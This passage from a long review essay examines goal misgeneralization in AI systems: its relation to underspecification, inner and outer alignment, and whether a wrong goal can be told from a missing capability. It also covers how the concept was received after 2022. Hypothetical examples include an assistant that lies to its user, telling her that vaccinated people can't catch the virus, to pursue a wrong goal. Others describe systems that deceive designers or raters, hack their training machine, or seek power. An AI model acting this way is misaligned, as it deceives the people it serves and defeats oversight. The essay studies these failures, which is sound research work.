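The known failure closest to goal misgeneralization is underspecification, which Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described in 2020. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training domain but behave differently in use. Shah's formal model has nearly the same structure, with two settings of a network's parameters that both do well on the training data but then behave differently.

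An example in an appendix by Shah and colleagues shows how far underspecification can go towards explaining a wrong goal. It involves no neural network at all. An assistant has to learn how Alice likes to book flights, and it scores each flight by

$$\theta_{cost} \times \text{cost} + \theta_{stops} \times \text{stops} + \theta_{night} \times \text{night},$$

where "night" is 1 if any part of the journey is at night and 0 otherwise. Alice's real weights are −1, −5 and −3. She dislikes stops most of all, and she also dislikes night flights and high prices. The assistant sees two of her past choices and looks for weights that would predict them. It happens to settle on 1, −5 and 2.

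| Flight | Alice's weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| First list: non-stop, night, cost 7 (chosen) | −10 | 9 |
| First list: one stop, night, cost 4 | −12 | 1 |
| First list: one stop, day, cost 8 | −13 | 3 |
| Second list: non-stop, night, cost 8 (chosen) | −11 | 10 |
| Second list: one stop, night, cost 5 | −13 | 2 |
| Second list: one stop, day, cost 7 | −12 | 2 |

Both sets of weights give the highest score to the flight Alice chose on each list, because the only non-stop flight was always an expensive one at night. Suppose the next list has a non-stop day flight priced at 4 and a non-stop night flight priced at 8. Alice's weights score these flights −4 and −11, so she would take the day flight. The learned weights score them 4 and 10, so the assistant books the night flight.

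Langosco and colleagues also compare goal misgeneralization to a problem from research on inferring rewards from behavior, which Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh called "experimental unidentifiability" in 2016. The observed behavior is optimal under two reward functions that would require different behavior elsewhere. Amin and Singh distinguished this from "representational unidentifiability", a harmless ambiguity that arises because some changes to a reward function don't affect which behavior is best. For instance, doubling all of Alice's weights would double every score in the table without changing any of her choices.

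The critics can account for the flight assistant without a new term, but they can't predict from underspecification how it will fail. An underspecified training procedure may produce either a good model or one that breaks down, or either of two models whose accuracy differs slightly on a rare kind of input. The definition of goal misgeneralization also requires that the system keep the abilities it needs and that its behavior fit some other goal. The flight assistant meets both requirements rather easily, since its makers could give it Alice's goal by changing two of its three weights.

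In the gridworld with apples and shields, the training data contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart, as Shah and colleagues point out. The agent ate some apples and earned reward for them, but it never earned any for picking up a shield. It overvalued shields anyway, because doing so reduced its reward only slightly while there were monsters around. One can still call this case underspecified if the test is how well the policies score, but the data were not ambiguous.

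Researchers also use "underspecification" in different ways. Shah and colleagues use underspecified feedback to distinguish goal misgeneralization from a flawed reward, while *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* names under-specification as a frequent cause of flawed objectives. Someone who dropped the term "goal misgeneralization" and spoke only of underspecification would have to explain which of these they meant.

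The older concepts explain causes better than the new one does. Shah and colleagues concede that their framing shows only that training could produce either the intended goal or a wrong one, and cannot predict which. Predicting the outcome requires knowing which solutions the architecture and learning algorithm favor, and researchers working on shortcuts and inductive biases were already studying that.

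### Competence and its consequences

The main reply to the charge of relabeling is that a failure has different consequences when the agent remains competent. Shah and colleagues showed this with the agent that followed its partner around the colored spheres. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. With the misleading partner, it still steered around obstacles as well as before, but following that partner earned it a total reward far below the 0 or 1 it would usually have earned by doing nothing or moving at random.

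"Distributional shift" describes both of these changes, so the term doesn't capture the clear difference in score between them. The size of that difference depends on the partner, though. The experimenters deliberately chose the worst order, and a partner that was merely confused would have lowered the agent's score less.

A hypothetical case makes the same point about more capable systems. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, an AI assistant learns to arrange Alice's social life. She always meets her friends in restaurants, so "book a restaurant" and "book what Alice prefers" lead to the same bookings. During the pandemic she asks for a video call. An assistant that has learned the wrong goal, booking restaurants, knows she would prefer the call but uses its knowledge of her to talk her into going out, telling her that vaccinated people can't catch the virus.

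A classifier that detects snow can't do anything like this, so the comparison with shortcuts understates the worry. But the scheduler is hypothetical, and it has abilities that none of the systems in the 2022 experiments had. People who found the new name unnecessary were mostly talking about existing models, while its supporters were mostly thinking about later ones.

#### Remedies

If goal misgeneralization is a separate problem, it should need some remedies of its own. But much of what Shah and colleagues recommend is general advice about robustness. They suggest more varied training, and in their replication of CoinRun a little variety was enough. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could then find coins anywhere in the level. In the gridworld with monsters, longer training episodes fixed the problem because they gave the agent practice after the monsters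 were gone.

Shah's group also suggests asking a human when hypotheses disagree, much like the KWIK approach that Taylor and colleagues recommended in 2016 for ambiguous data of any kind. The group notes that a system that waits for all its hypotheses to agree may be too cautious to be useful. So far, the critics who say the new name relabels known failures have the stronger argument.

A critic might say that no system can be robust to everything, which is a theorem in learning theory if every conceivable change of conditions is allowed. Shah and colleagues answer that the worst failures would come from a system that deceives its designers, and that such a system must in some sense know it isn't doing what they want. Two further proposals use that knowledge, so they do depend on the distinction. Researchers could look for the knowledge with tools that examine the network's internal computation,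 or have another model with access to it report the bad behavior. Neither would help with the car in the snow, whose network doesn't contain the knowledge that it has missed the red light.

The argument is strong, but it applies to a narrower class of failures than the name covers. Neither the CoinRun agent, which misses the coin, nor the flight assistant contains information about its error that would help an inspector.

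### Generalization as the unit

Shah's early doubts were about whether researchers should understand the problem in terms of goals at all, not about whether wrong goals were already a known failure.

In 2021, the CoinRun researchers described two ways of dividing up the alignment problem, one of which they credited to Shah. The objective-focused approach comes from the work on mesa-optimizers and Hubinger's definitions. In this approach, designers first have to find a training objective that would reward good behavior in every situation the system will meet, and then make sure the system adopts that objective.

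In the generalization-focused approach, designers first have to get the behavior they want on the training distribution, then make sure the system never behaves catastrophically on any input. Shah called these tasks "strong performance in normal situations" and "acceptable behavior in all situations". Neither task is defined in terms of the system's goal.

One attraction is that designers can check the first task, because they can watch how a system behaves in training. They can't check how an objective would score every possible situation, and the scores it would have given in situations outside training have no effect on the trained system.

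Hubinger defined outer alignment by what a system would do if it performed optimally with perfect training and unlimited data. One reader objected that a system could get a perfect score on any finite set of data by memorizing the answers, which would not show that it was trying to do what people want. Hubinger replied that he meant all the inputs the system is ever given, including those it receives after release. That answers the objection, but it means nobody could establish that an objective is outer aligned until the system is no longer in use.

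The two approaches also classify some failures differently. For example, a reward function written for terrain without lava might happen to give +100 for stepping into lava. The system never encounters lava in training, then walks into the first lava lake it finds after release. Under Hubinger's definition, this is a failure of outer alignment, because the reward is bad in a situation the system encounters. Under the generalization-focused approach, it is a failure of robustness, because the reward only had to produce good behavior in training, and it did.

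The approach also has gaps. A reader asked about a system that hacks the computer it is training on and does catastrophic things over the internet before training ends. Taken literally, the approach would count this as a failure of the training objective because it happens during training. Yet there may be nothing wrong with how the objective scores behavior. Requiring that a system never be catastrophic on any input is also extremely demanding, and it gives researchers little idea of where to look. If a system has an internal goal that they can read, the objective-focused approach gives them a specific thing to look for.

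The CoinRun group partly accepted this objection. It thought robustness failures probably lie on a spectrum from lost competence to competent pursuit of the wrong goal, but it kept separate terms for the two ends because they are so different.

### Shah's position from 2020 to 2022

In his Alignment Newsletter in November 2020, Shah wrote that he was glad Hubinger had made his definitions clear. But Shah said he usually used the terms differently, and he expected no clear divide between capability robustness and objective robustness.

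In 2021, he "strongly" preferred the generalization-focused approach, and added that his agreement was not independent evidence because the description drew on his own talks and comments. But that approach's argument for risk already relied on the distinction he had been reluctant to draw, between a system's capabilities and its objectives. The danger was a system that still acts competently and with large effects in new situations, but no longer serves what people want. That same year, he praised the CoinRun experiment for separating capabilities from objectives in this way.

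Then he proposed the name "goal misgeneralization" and became one of the two lead authors on the paper that defined it. The paper's structure suggests that he hadn't changed his mind. Shah and colleagues start with a general model of misgeneralization and treat wrong goals as a special case. They define a goal by behavior, whether or not the system represents it internally. In their view, a system can even have different goals in different settings, so its behavior doesn't reveal a single objective.

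The expectation that differences would be gradual also held up. Shah and colleagues describe a range of possible goals in the gridworld with monsters, from preferring shields only when monsters are present to always preferring them. The agent they tested fell somewhere between the two.

The 2022 definition did add a test for sorting failures into two kinds, which Shah's 2020 comment lacked. The test uses the idea that a capable system needs only a little tuning, a criterion that Shah and his co-authors called provisional. The most likely reading is that he held both views throughout, seeing generalization as the problem to solve and wrong goals as the part of it he feared most, and that by 2022 he thought some cases were clear enough to deserve a name.

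### Whether generalization can be correct

The name he chose has also drawn complaints. One forum commenter disliked "misgeneralization" because it can suggest that there is a natural, correct way to generalize, which a system will find unless something goes wrong. The commenter thought no such way exists, because many rules fit any set of training data and the one people want is special only because they want it. That rule needn't be the simplest that fits, or the fastest to compute, so the commenter saw no reason to expect training to favor it.

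The person arguing with the commenter thought human beings were evidence to the contrary. In that person's view, people start with weak genetic tendencies and a reward system in the brain, and nearly all of them grow up with values such as empathy. Hardly anyone pretends to be kind for 25 years and then turns on their family. The commenter replied that this proves very little, because we work out what "human values" are by looking at how most people behave, so most people would match those values whatever they had learned.

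The human case can't show that correct generalization comes easily, because nobody decided in advance what would count as correct. The reply is persuasive on this point, but it doesn't settle whether the biases of neural networks favor the goals designers want, which is an empirical question.

The complaint does not apply to the definition, because Shah and colleagues measure the failure against the goal the designers intended and do not assume that any generalization is correct by nature. Likewise, Langosco and colleagues would count the agent's preference for yellow gems over red lines as misgeneralization only if the designers had wanted lines. The complaint works better as a warning that a reader who sees only the name might well assume that good generalization is the default.

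#### "Malgeneralization"

In a different debate, another commenter proposed "malgeneralization" instead, arguing that the system hasn't failed to generalize. In the commenter's deliberately extreme thought experiment, a model represents the world entirely in terms of quantum fields, and training rewards it for predicting the words of a wise philosopher. The designers hope it will learn what the philosopher thinks, but it could do equally well by predicting the sound waves in the part of the room where the philosopher sits. After the philosopher leaves, the model still predicts the sound waves there perfectly, but its output is no longer moral philosophy.

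The commenter's opponent said that ordinary practice should catch this, because engineers test models on data held back from training. But held-back data normally come from the same source as the training data, so the philosopher was present for those too. After release, the designers want the answers the philosopher would have given to new questions, and nobody records those answers. The opponent thought that many machine learning researchers would find such an all-knowing model far-fetched, and that a company whose product got worse after release would have every reason to fix it.

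This second point is fair for failures that customers notice. It is less reassuring when nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, as in the thought experiment. Either way, "malgeneralization" would describe the delivery robot as well as "misgeneralization" does. The established term sounds like an error of learning, which is a drawback because the robot may have learned everything it needed.

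### Inner and outer alignment

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that some supposed failures of inner alignment were really failures of outer alignment. He considered an objective outer aligned if every policy that scores best on it is good. Fully optimizing such an objective produces a good system, whatever is going on inside it, so an inner goal can cause trouble only if the optimization was imperfect. The CoinRun agent earned its reward in training about as reliably as possible, so on this view the fault would lie with the designers' objective and the levels they applied it to.

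A critic replied that Wentworth had treated the training environment as part of the objective. Christiano, Hubinger and Mikulik had all described systems that do well in training and go wrong later, and none of them had meant that the optimization was incomplete. Wentworth accepted that his category could be split into two questions. The first is whether the reward function would favor good policies in deployment, and the second is whether policies that do well in training also do well in deployment. He called the second question robustness and said it had nothing to do with whether the system contained an inner optimizer.

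That concession brought his view close to the 2022 definition, which also classes the failure as one of generalization and doesn't require internal search. He objected to the term "inner alignment", and his objection doesn't apply very well to "goal misgeneralization".

The objection that the designers are to blame is harder to dismiss, because they put the coin at the end of every training level and so left the goal ambiguous. The CoinRun group replied that this ambiguity is itself the problem. Even an objective that would score every possible situation correctly can't fully determine what a system does beyond its training examples. Langosco and colleagues later made the same point about their own games, where the training levels don't determine which features of the screen the reward depends on. Goal misgeneralization is then unavoidable unless the learning algorithm happens to be biased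 towards the intended answer.

Designers can remove an ambiguity they know about, as by moving the coin, but they can't do this for everything that stays constant during training. Shah and colleagues mention, for example, that there is no major world war, that clean water is fairly cheap in developed countries, and that quantum computers have not replaced ordinary ones. A system might have learned a goal that depends on any of these conditions. Blaming the resulting failure on a badly chosen training set is accurate enough, but nobody knows how to choose one that varies all of them.

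Alex Turner rejected the division between inner and outer alignment. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley summarized his essay in *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023). The essay criticizes a common three-step strategy. Under this strategy, designers capture what they want in a loss function to a very high degree, train the AI on it, and get the AI to care only about optimizing that function. Turner argued that each step contains either a serious but avoidable difficulty or an unnecessary assumption.

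Goal misgeneralization doesn't depend on the last step. A delivery robot that takes the mail to the mail room in every building has generalized as intended, even if its goal is to deliver mail and not to score points. The concept does depend on the first step, because Shah and colleagues define the intended goal by the scoring function, and without a function that captures what people want, no one can tell a wrong goal from a wrong reward. If designers never have such a function for the advanced systems that worry people, a correct reward with a wrong goal will be much easier to find in games like CoinRun than in those systems.

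## Whether a wrong goal can be told apart from a missing capability

Even when the reward is correct, someone has to decide whether a failing system has the wrong goal or lacks an ability. When the CoinRun researchers presented their results in June 2021, they also published an argument that the definitions then in use could not distinguish the two kinds of failure. The distinction had seemed easy in CoinRun because the agent got past every obstacle and ran by the coin, which made it hard to call the agent incompetent.

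### The collapse argument

Hubinger's 2020 definitions use the idea of a system's behavioral objective, which he made more precise as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from unlimited data. Inverse reinforcement learning infers, from a system's behavior, a reward function that would explain it. The observer has to assume something about how well the system pursues its reward, and the CoinRun group found a problem whichever assumption the observer makes.

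Suppose the observer assumes that the system always acts optimally. The observer must then infer a reward function under which the delivery robot is right to bump into the glass partitions, perhaps one that gives it a point for every collision. Judged by that reward function, the robot performs perfectly in every building. Under this assumption, no system could lack capability robustness, and every failure would be a failure of the objective.

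Such a reward function would also be useless, because it only restates the policy. An observer who had it would already know what the robot does in every situation, and could decide whether the robot was safe without discussing its goals.

An observer who allows for mistakes could say, as most people would, that the robot is trying to reach the mail room and failing because it can't make sense of glass. But the observer then has to decide which actions are mistakes, and the CoinRun group saw no clear way to tell a bias from a strange preference. A robot that always pauses for ten seconds beside a window may be slow to process bright images, or it may have learned to value being near windows.

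Measuring competence by the training objective doesn't separate a wrong goal from a missing capability. The robot among the glass partitions then counts as incompetent, but the objective inferred from its behavior also differs from the training objective, so it has an objective failure too. Inferring the objective from a limited set of observations, such as the training episodes, doesn't help either, because many objectives fit any such set but imply different behavior in the new situations that matter.

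### A capability failure in a planning robot

A reader of *2-D Robustness* raised the same difficulty by asking for an example of a capability failure that was not also an objective failure. Someone suggested robots that search for plans using a hand-written reward function. In unfamiliar surroundings, the search is too weak to find a high-scoring plan. They had toy examples from their own research and had heard from their doctoral adviser that planners in self-driving cars have similar trouble.

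The reader asked why this wasn't also a failure of the objective, if the objective was to maximize reward. The best answer is probably that anyone can read the reward function in the robot's program. If the programmers install a better search and leave the reward alone, the robot does better, so the problem was the search and not the goal.

An observer who watched only the robot's movements would find it harder to tell a wrong goal from a missing capability. The same person pointed out that an observer who assumed the robot planned perfectly would infer a reward function different from the one the programmers had written. So the distinction is real in this robot, but seeing it requires information about how the robot works.

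Trained networks rarely come with a labeled reward function. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* defines "internally-represented goals" to include both explicit reward models and implicitly learned representations that play the same role. If researchers could find these representations reliably, they could treat a network much like the planning robot. But a representation found in one part of an agent may not guide its behavior. In the CoinRun agent, the critic assigned value to the wall, while the actor ran straight through it.

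### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, had already proved a general result of this kind. They wanted to know whether an AI system could learn what people want by watching them, but the mathematics applies to any policy. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. A planner and a reward function are compatible with an observed policy $\pi$ if

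$$p(R) = \pi.$$

For every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, there is a planner that makes them compatible. One such planner produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Behavior alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

The delivery robot that passes the mail room and drives to the end of the corridor has at least these five descriptions:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
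| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the robot does in each situation, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the robot does in each situation, 0 for anything else |
| Drives to the end of the corridor regardless of reward | 0 for everything |
| Plans routes well | Points for reaching the end of the corridor |
| Plans routes well but overlooks doors on the left | Points for reaching the mail room |

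People would argue about the last two rows, since one describes a wrong goal and the other a missing capability. The first three rows fit perfectly but explain nothing, and are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest description favors the degenerate pairs. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair produces the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few lines of code can turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs, so these are close to the minimum complexity. Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a reward function from its opposite, because reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner minimize instead of maximize gives the same behavior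 with a program that is hardly any longer.

A sensible description of a person is probably much longer. It would have to record, for instance, how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argued for this claim informally and called it a conjecture. The rest of the argument also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the preferred answer is the shortest program.

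Watching the robot in more buildings would not remove the problem in general. Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the observer already knows the whole policy, so more observation would add no information. This ambiguity is therefore worse than the one Amin and Singh called experimental unidentifiability, which an observer can resolve by watching an optimal agent in enough environments.

Telling a wrong goal apart from a missing capability requires normative assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational.

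The person who had suggested the planning robot used this to defend *2-D Robustness*. They said the theorem shows only that behavior is not enough to divide a policy into goals and abilities, not that the division is impossible. People can often tell incompetence from bad intentions, and researchers can fine-tune a model (train it a little more) or change its prompt to see whether the failure goes away.

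The appeal to everyday judgment is the weaker part of this defense. People form their assumptions by dealing with other people, and those assumptions may not suit a network that learned a video game from pixels. Experiments on the model are more convincing because they add information that the policy doesn't contain. Two networks could behave identically in every building and still respond differently to the same extra training, so a theorem about policies doesn't rule out telling them apart this way.

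### Goals as useful predictions

The working definitions all rely on some assumption beyond the observed behavior. In 2021, Koch and colleagues assumed that a goal has to help predict behavior. They took this from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a thing by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. They said this assumption rules out a reward function that gives points for whatever the policy does.

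That answers the collapse argument fairly well. A reward for every collision doesn't help an observer predict what the robot will do among the glass partitions, because the observer has to know where the robot will crash before writing the reward function. The robot therefore has no behavioral objective in the new building, and its failure is a capability failure.

It is hard to decide whether a system has a goal by asking how useful that description is, because usefulness comes in degrees and depends on who is predicting. Dennett's own borderline case is a thermostat. "It wants the room to be near the set temperature" describes it well, but so does "it turns on the heating when the room is cold", and neither is much simpler. A clearer case is the network that proposed moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Even without search, the network is far easier to describe as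 trying to win than by listing its millions of parameters.

Koch and colleagues admitted that their definition was informal and wanted a more rigorous one. They also thought a better classification might eventually replace the distinction between objectives and capabilities.

### Agents and devices

The thermostat and AlphaGo examples come from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, which turns the intentional stance into a calculation. A device is a system that the observer describes directly, by a rule from inputs to outputs. An agent is one that the observer describes by the function it optimizes. The calculation has four steps:

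1. List possible devices and give each a prior weight, which is how plausible it seems before any behavior is observed. Do the same for possible goals.
2. Work out how probable the observed behavior $\tau$ is under each device $d$, and add up the results by weight to get $M_d(\tau) = \sum_d w_d\, P(\tau \mid d)$.
3. Work out how probable the behavior is for an agent with each goal $u$ that usually takes one of the best actions but sometimes errs at random. Add these up to get $M_g(\tau) = \sum_u w_u\, P(\tau \mid u)$.
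4. If agents and devices seemed equally likely at the start, the probability that the system is an agent is

$$\frac{M_g(\tau)}{M_g(\tau) + M_d(\tau)}.$$

In the 2022 revision of their paper, Koch and colleagues used this method to define goal misgeneralization. When a policy earns low reward in the test environment, its goal has misgeneralized if its behavior there looks more like an agent's than a device's. If the behavior looks more like a device's, the policy has lost its capabilities.

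#### An invented example with ten junctions

Suppose a robot driving through a building comes to ten junctions where it can turn left or right. It turns right every time, which takes it directly to a storeroom that nobody asked it to visit.

The observer's devices all turn at random, so a device would take this path with a probability of $(1/2)^{10} = 1/1024$, or about 0.001. The observer also lists twenty equally likely targets in the building, including the storeroom, and assumes that an agent follows the right path to its target 90% of the time. An agent would then take the robot's path with a probability of at least $0.9/20 = 0.045$, since agents with other targets might occasionally take it by mistake. The path is about 46 times as likely for an agent as for a device. By the 2022 definition, the robot is about 98% likely to be an agent, and its goal has misgeneralized.

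A colleague points out that the observer has left out a very simple device, one that always turns right. They give it a prior weight of 0.1 and leave 0.9 for the random devices. It produces the observed path with certainty, so the total for devices rises to

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{1024} \approx 0.101.$$

This is more than twice the figure for agents. The probability that the robot is an agent drops to about 31%, and the same drive now counts as a capability failure. Any weight above about 4.4% for the right-turning device would reverse the verdict.

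Driving through more junctions of the same kind wouldn't help, since the right-turning device would predict every right turn, but driving in a different building might. Suppose the route to the storeroom there includes some left turns, and the robot takes it. The right-turning device gives that drive a probability of zero. Over both drives, the agents' figure is at least $0.9 \times 0.9/20 = 0.0405$, while the devices' figure is less than one in a million, so the robot now counts as an agent.

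A well-chosen test can distinguish between two specific descriptions, as when the CoinRun group made the wall permeable to tell "move right" from "go to the wall." But the observer has to think of the alternatives first. The original delivery robot could also be a device that drives forward, steers around anything in the way and stops at a wall. If the observer gives that rule enough prior weight, the robot, the report's standard example of a wrong goal, counts as a capability failure instead.

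#### The check in a gridworld

The 2022 paper checked its definition on scripted paths through a grid of 20 cells by 20. The experimenters fixed a usual goal cell and generated four kinds of path:

| Path | Failure or success it imitates |
|---|---|
| From a random start, the shortest route to the usual goal, which has not moved | Success in familiar conditions |
| From a random start, the shortest route to the usual goal, although the real goal has moved | Goal misgeneralization |
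| From a random start, 50 random moves, unless the path crosses a familiar route to the goal, which it then follows | Capability failure |
| From a random start, the shortest route to the real goal wherever it is | Success under distributional shift |

The path of random moves simulates a policy that has memorized one route and cannot navigate anywhere else, while the path to the old location simulates the mouse that went to the corner after the experimenters moved the cheese.

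This is a sensible check that the definition can work, but an easy one. The scripts, not a trained network, determined which paths had a goal. The list of possible goals contained every accessible cell as well as the real goal, so the correct description was always available. The devices could also react only to their last move and the kind of cell directly ahead (empty, wall, start or goal), with no information about their position on the grid. A device with a table giving a move for each of the 400 cells could reproduce the whole policy of going to the usual goal.

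#### Choosing the weights

Orseau and colleagues considered several ways to make the weights less arbitrary, one of which is to include every computable device and give each a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of its shortest description in bits. But some of those devices are programs that can imitate any agent, so describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits. The evidence for an agent therefore can't grow beyond a fixed limit, however long the observer watches.

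Taking computing time into account weakens this effect but can cause the opposite problem. The calculation penalizes devices for the computation they use but doesn't penalize agents for working out their best actions, so almost everything may look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau's group suggested reducing the weight of each goal from $2^{-\ell}$ to $2^{-2\ell}$. A goal that takes ten bits to describe would then have a weight of about one in a million instead of one in a thousand. This change is presumably meant to produce reasonable verdicts, so it relies on someone's existing idea of what a reasonable verdict is.

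The same choice arises in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024). Its comparison with the earlier method allows either equal weights for all goals or weights of $2^{-\lambda\ell}$, where the researcher sets the constant $\lambda$.

The assumption that agents err at random is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and they note that repeated errors of the same kind distort inferences about an agent's goal. If a robot had the goal of reaching the mail room but always overlooked doors on the left, it would appear to have the goal of reaching somewhere else.

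### Capability as quick tuning

Shah and colleagues avoid prior weights by testing directly for the missing capability, which they measure by how much tuning the system would need to do the intended task. A goal is consistent with the system's behavior if the system does the corresponding task well without any tuning. A system's goals are therefore the capabilities it shows without further tuning.

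This gives a good answer to the collapse argument. Suppose someone insists that the robot among the glass partitions has the goal of hitting glass. Shah's group can grant this for the sake of argument, because goal misgeneralization also requires that the robot be capable of reaching the mail room. If teaching it to find its way past glass would take nearly as long as training a new robot, it has a capability failure whatever goal one gives it. (For their own examples, Shah and colleagues also require that the goal be a "non-trivial task", which would probably exclude hitting glass anyway.)

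The added requirement makes their definition narrower than the one based on agents and devices. Under the broader definition, a robot that can't recognize doors could still have a misgeneralized goal if the way it drove to the end of the corridor looked more like an agent's behavior than a device's.

It remains unclear how quickly a system must learn the intended behavior to count as already capable of it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that training a delivery robot from scratch takes 10,000 episodes. One robot that misses the mail room learns to turn into it after 100 extra episodes, so it had the capability. Another needs 9,000, so it didn't. A robot that needs 3,000 could be classified either way. The definition makes the difference between a wrong goal and a missing capability a matter of degree, measured by how much extra training the intended behavior takes.

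The answer also depends on the kind of tuning. A language model might fail a task with one prompt and succeed with a better one, but need fine-tuning for another task. If every attempt fails, the model may lack the ability, or nobody may have found the right prompt. Tuning could also create the ability, which is why the comparison with training from scratch matters.

Deciding what an AI system is capable of raises what Shah and colleagues call "a thorny question", even for the simple assistant that books Alice's flights. They counted setting its three weights by hand as quick tuning. By that standard, the assistant is capable of choosing the most expensive flight, but not the flight with the fewest daytime legs, because it has no feature for daytime legs. If they had only allowed tuning it by showing it more of Alice's choices, its capabilities might have been different.

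### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered to cause an error, often so slightly that a person can't see the change. An image classifier may give a completely different label to a picture that still looks like a panda. In the discussion under *2-D Robustness*, one participant offered this kind of error as a pure capability failure, since a classifier has no internal search and so can't be a mesa-optimizer. The reader who had asked for an example replied that the error was just as much an objective failure if the objective was to classify pandas accurately.

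Another participant thought that if the panda picture wasn't a capability problem, the training objective was at fault. Training rewards a classifier for low error on ordinary pictures, and the classifier can achieve this partly by using faint patterns that stop working when someone tampers with them. On this view, the panda picture would be a case of flawed rewards.

In 2021, Koch and colleagues called adversarial examples a well-known kind of capability failure, including cases where one game-playing agent defeats another by moving in ways that confuse it. In their 2022 revision, they left open whether adversarial examples are capability failures, because the answer depends on whether one regards them as bugs or features.

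In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues distinguished two reasons an image classifier might mislabel a picture after an attacker alters its pixels. If the altered pixels simply confuse the network, the error is a bug, and "capability failure" is a good name for it. But the network may have learned faint patterns that people don't notice and that do go along with pandas in the training pictures. When an attacker replaces the panda pattern with that of another animal, the network correctly detects the new pattern and labels the picture accordingly, so its ability to detect patterns is intact but it is using the wrong ones.

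That description makes the altered panda resemble the wolf classifier that relied on snow, which Shah and colleagues are willing to view as a case of goal misgeneralization. Their tuning test could in principle settle the panda case too. The network had the capability if a little training on altered pictures made it rely on what people see, but not if it needed to learn pandas almost from scratch. The answer might differ between networks.

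The intentional stance does not firmly settle whether the network has a wrong goal or lacks a capability. Someone with software that can measure the faint pattern can predict the network's errors very well by assuming that it labels pictures by that pattern, but the errors seem random to someone who only looks at the pictures. People's shared assumptions about competence are least helpful here, because no human makes this mistake.

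### A spectrum with two names

The CoinRun group responded to its own argument by placing robustness failures on a spectrum and naming each end. This is reasonable if cases near the ends keep their classification when the observer's assumptions change a little, and they mostly do. The robot lost among the glass partitions is a capability failure under the intentional stance, under the agents-and-devices definition with any ordinary choice of weights, and under the tuning test if the robot would take a long time to retrain. The CoinRun agent is nearly as clear a case of goal misgeneralization, though someone could still call it a device that runs right and jumps.

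The collapse argument therefore refutes the strong claim that behavior alone is enough to separate an agent's goals from its abilities, but not the weaker claim that people who share some modest assumptions can sort many failures in the same way. Researchers need such assumptions to infer almost anything about an agent's preferences, so it would be odd to reject the distinction just because it requires them.

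The distinction's usefulness also depends on how many failures are clearly a wrong goal or clearly a missing capability. If most were like the altered panda, using two names would cause more arguments than it settled. The examples from 2021 and 2022 can't show how common such cases are. Shah and colleagues suggest measuring how often goal misgeneralization occurs when a previously fixed feature of training is changed, which would be a better guide.

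The terms "missing capability" and "wrong goal" seem justified for now as names for the two ends of a spectrum. They are useful when they change what someone does next, such as improving a robot's map or finding out which goal it has learned. They are much less useful as categories that every failure must fit into, or as two quantities that researchers could measure separately. For failures in the middle, the amount of tuning needed to get the intended behavior is more informative than either name, and researchers can report it without first agreeing on what the system's goal is.

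## How the concept was received after 2022

The 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues seems not to have fit any one category well. The first of its eight keywords on the conference page is robustness, but another covers fairness, justice and safety, and three are some variety of "Everything Else". Conference keywords are weak evidence, but later reviews, surveys and teaching materials also disagreed about where goal misgeneralization belonged. Some put it under robustness and others under misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that conflict with what people want.

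### Robustness or misalignment

In a review published on 1 November 2022, four weeks after the paper by Shah and colleagues, eight of DeepMind's alignment researchers treated goal misgeneralization as a cause of misalignment. The review covered the arguments that misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe. *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022) later collected it with the team's other posts on the subject. Most of the eight had also worked on the paper, so the review shows how the people who defined the term wanted to use it and is not evidence of its reception by outsiders.

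The DeepMind review sorts each argument by its technical cause and by the path from that cause to catastrophe. The cause is specification gaming, goal misgeneralization or both. The path runs through either a system that seeks power or complicated interactions between many systems that people depend on and can't easily switch off. The review therefore treats goal misgeneralization as a kind of misalignment, but it still uses distributional shift to separate it from specification gaming. The team said it based this distinction on the usual one in machine learning, between failures on the training distribution and failures outside it.

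To draw that line, the team defined good feedback as feedback on the training data that rewards exactly the outputs a competent, well-motivated AI would choose. If any of the feedback is bad, the failure counts as specification gaming. The main drawback, which the team pointed out, is that a single bad rating among a huge number changes the classification even if it had no effect on what the system learned. A chatbot that learns from a million human ratings has almost certainly received a bad one, so the definition, taken literally, would make nearly every failure of a commercial chatbot a case of specification gaming. The scheme does allow one case to have both causes, and five of the arguments in the review involved both.

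One reader questioned why the case for worrying about AI should assume a system that secretly plans to gain power, when training on human ratings already favors answers that deceive the raters. Another person replied that a model that only deceives the people it talks to would do limited harm, because it would have no larger aim. The reader answered that companies will hand much of the economy to AI systems because it is profitable, and that deceptive systems could do enormous damage there without any such aim. The other person accepted that specification gaming alone could lead to catastrophe in the wrong social conditions. If so, goal misgeneralization is one possible cause of disaster, but the case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on it.

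*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, also treats the concept as part of misalignment. They introduce it at the start of a section on misaligned goals that a system represents internally. They expect systems to learn whichever goals go along with reward most consistently, and give three reasons why these might be the wrong ones:

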